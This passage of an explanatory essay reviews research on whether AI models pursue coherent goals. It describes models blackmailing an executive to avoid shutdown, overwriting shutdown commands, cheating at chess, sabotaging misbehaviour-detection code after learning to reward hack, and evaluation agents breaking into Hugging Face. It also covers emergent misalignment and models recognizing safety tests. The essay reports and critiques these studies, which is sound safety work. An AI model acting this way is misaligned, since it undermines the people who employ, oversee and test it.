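Another test of consistency assumes that anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison only if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

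| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Consistency did not rise steadily with model size, contrary to the trend in *Utility Engineering*, but reasoning improved it in all three models. The test is strict because a single small dip in the six steps up between seven versions means failure. A model with a 95% chance of getting each step right would pass only 0.95^6 ≈ 74% of the time. The best score therefore suggests preferences that are mostly in order but have many small faults.

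*The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) found cruder inconsistencies when models chose between broad values. Models including GPT-4o favoured tradition over conformity 70% of the time and conformity over stimulation 80% of the time, but chose tradition and stimulation equally often.

For safety, it matters more whether these preferences affect anything besides how models answer questions about them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models, and these correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, they promised that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving a number of lives in a certain country, if the entry won. A panel of other language models compared pairs of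 entries without seeing the promises.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal for effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

A utility maximizer that believed the promise would have worked harder for the outcomes it preferred. The models could have done better work, since they did when the prompt asked for it. They may not have believed the promise, but they did write weaker entries for the harmful causes. Developers probably train models to avoid the harmful causes the researchers picked, so the weaker entries may reflect that training more than a general ranking of outcomes. The results give little support to the idea that a consistent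 ranking of outcomes already drives what these models do.

### Random and systematic mistakes

A paperclip machine would fail in the same way every time, because all its actions serve one goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far the mistakes of real models follow such a pattern. They divided a model's error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

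If the correct answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 4² = 16 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so its bias is 0, its variance is 16 and its error-incoherence is 1. Both models have the same total error, but only the one that always answers 14 behaves as if it had the wrong target.

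The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This also held between long and short attempts at the same question, so question difficulty cannot fully explain it.

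The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed the same or fell as models grew, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks were better both at aiming for the right point and at reaching it reliably, but their aim improved faster with size.

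The researchers concluded that future AI failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had correct answers, which gave the models little opportunity to reveal an unwanted goal, and the researchers believed that training had rewarded roughly what developers wanted. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, which was Bostrom's concern in the paperclip story, systematic error will make up most of the total error as models improve.

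Developers can also reduce variance. When the researchers averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. Averaging does not work for irreversible actions, such as sending an email. Training models for longer tasks may help more, and Amodei expects them to stay coherent for longer as they take on such tasks. All the models in the study came out in the first half of 2025, so its results are weak evidence about the much more capable systems of late 2026.

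### Blackmail in a fictional company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether 16 models from several developers would harm their employers. Each model was given a job at a fictional company and access to email. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

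This looks like Omohundro's prediction come true, since no one had told the models to protect themselves.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object that the researchers had written a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. The scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal. It shows that models can produce blackmail, but it is little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary work.

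Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming to ape-language experiments. In one of those experiments, the psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee named Nim could form sentences. When he reviewed recordings of the lessons, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realizing it. Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in scheming research, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions and unclear theories. In a well-known story from 2023, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and operated it for the model.

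Summerfield and colleagues raise a similar problem with experiments on shutdown. In one, researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict with a harmless story, for example by telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If the model wavers there too, the shutdown experiment has revealed confusion about conflicting instructions. Confusion is a less convincing explanation for models that overwrote the command after being explicitly told not to.

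In one study, researchers had models play chess against a very strong chess program, and OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. Cheating is a more direct way to win than resisting shutdown, which is what Omohundro imagined a chess robot would do.

Amodei answers the objection that contrived tests entrap models by arguing that real training may contain traps too. Developers train models in a huge variety of situations, and may notice only afterwards that one of those situations made bad behaviour the logical response. This is a good reason to take contrived tests seriously as warnings, but it does not help anyone estimate how common the behaviour is.

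Today's models are also trained on text that includes the early thinkers' predictions. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report that when someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". Nothing in its training could plausibly have rewarded that goal, and they think the model learned it from stories about dangerous AI.

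A model that acts like the AI in Bostrom's story is not independent evidence that his reasoning was right, because it may have learned the behaviour from that story. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's early training made the assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. Blackmail does the same harm whether a model arrives at it by reasoning or copies it from training text, but developers would have to prevent the two in different ways.

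Another case they mention is less naturally explained as imitating a villain. In a simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business and maximize its profits, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The model pursued the goal it had by means its developers would not have wanted, and it needed no secret goal to do so. Pursuing a goal by unwanted means is the oldest failure mode on the early thinkers' list.

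### A villain from bad code

The early thinkers' theories did not predict the result reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with a security hole and did not warn the user. The fine-tuned model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers that expressed a wish to harm people or rule over them. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned.

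*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes control experiments in which training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

A utility maximizer whose goal was to write insecure code would have no reason to insult humanity in an unrelated conversation. Goal misgeneralization is a closer match, because there too a model learns something other than what the examples were about. But the CoinRun agent learned to go right because that had always led to the coin, whereas nothing in the coding examples rewarded a goal of ruling over people.

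Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training data on other subjects also caused it (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, then asked it for quick ways to make money. Its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on another model, even though that model received only a score for each wrong answer and no examples to copy.

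To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that separates this activity into features, many of which respond to a recognizable idea. One feature had become much more active in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples also restored a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code.

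Marks and colleagues offer a general explanation that builds on janus's essay *Simulators*. A language model can imitate many characters, or *personas*, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Each training example is therefore also evidence about what sort of person the assistant is. Someone who secretly puts security holes in code is probably malicious, but a teacher who writes the same code for a lesson is not.

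Later experiments support part of this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with publicly available parameters. By strengthening a single feature, they could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and they could also return misaligned models almost to normal. But training text on a relevant subject was not enough to cause misalignment. The structure of the answers, or the typical phrasing of AI-written text, also mattered, which is hard to explain if the model only infers what kind of person would write the text.

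Other researchers question how much a persona explains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) criticizes one version of the theory for relying only on a correlation between a persona and bad behaviour, and points out that two rival explanations don't involve personas. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the theory does not predict how coherent the new persona will be. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters apart. If so, the bad behaviour has more to do with the model losing track of which character it is playing than with a malicious character carrying out a plan.

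Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the assistant persona accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. The underlying network might instead have aims of its own and play the helpful assistant only because doing so serves those aims. In that case, a model whose assistant persona seemed entirely benevolent could still take Bostrom's treacherous turn.

### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic training tasks where such cheating worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting misbehaviour, it tried to sabotage the code 12%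 of the time.

Amodei says this happened because Claude, after cheating against instructions, decided it was a "bad person" and acted accordingly. Anthropic solved the problem by changing the instructions to "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of misbehaviour. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which does not teach the child to bully.

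Rewards alone cannot explain the difference, because the model earned the same reward for cheating under both sets of instructions. How far misbehaviour spreads may also depend on details of training. In a similar experiment on real coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment, though the model deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

The early thinkers and the machine learning researchers had both predicted forms of the cheating, but neither group predicted that a model that cheated in one way would act against its developers in general.

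In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

That motive fits the machine learning tradition, because nobody had written a strange goal into the agents, and training that rewards high scores is likely to produce an interest in scoring. It also fits the experiment on o3 by Højmark and colleagues, in which the model followed its grader's preferences more as training went on.

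The agents' methods fit the older tradition better. An agent with almost any goal that depends on a score can benefit from knowing how the score works, and may need access to other people's computers to find out. Bostrom predicted that agents would seek such means even if nobody asked them to, which he called instrumental convergence. However, people discovered the break-in and could learn from it, whereas the early thinkers feared a single superintelligence that would wait to act until nobody could stop it, leaving people no chance to learn.

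### Three views of the danger

Amodei traces the usual argument that AI will take over back at least 20 years. In its current form, the argument is that a model trained on many kinds of tasks will learn a general tendency to seek power, because gaining power helps with most of them, and will then apply that tendency in the real world. Amodei accepts that this could happen but calls the argument vague, because it depends on how training in millions of situations will generalize, and he doubts that people who don't build AI can predict this.

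He proposes a broader reason for concern, which is that models pick up many strange traits in training, some of which will be persistent and some destructive. A model might conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players, or it might adopt the personality of a power-hungry character from fiction. This account fits emergent misalignment much better than the paperclip story does, but it is harder to test because almost any odd behaviour would be consistent with it.

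Yudkowsky and Soares reach a much more pessimistic conclusion from some of the same facts. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they stress that developers grow modern AI through training and do not write its goals line by line. Training rewards behaviour, and nobody can control which drives will produce it. They use evolution as their main comparison, as Yudkowsky did in 2007. They conclude that a superintelligent system would end up wanting something nobody intended, and that it could get more of it in a world without people.

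Emergent misalignment supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can produce motives nobody asked for. The research on preferences and inconsistent mistakes gives less support to their further claim that these strange motives would lead a system to pursue one lasting aim whatever the consequences. They can reply that a system able to defeat humanity would have to be much better at pursuing aims than the models in those studies. That may be true, but then their prediction about such a system still depends mainly on theory.

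Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high, Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. On this view, a capable model that pursues a high score has an incentive to deceive the people who grade it and eventually to take control of the grading, so a catastrophe does not require a programmer to write down a foolish goal.

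The three views differ on how much developers can learn from their own tests. Amodei hopes to find dangerous traits early and correct them, as Anthropic did when it changed its instructions about cheating. But he reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of its safety tests as tests. In another experiment, a model behaved worse after Anthropic's researchers altered its internal activity so that it treated a test as a real situation. A model could pass a safety test by gaming the grading, just as o3 tried to win at chess by rewriting the board.
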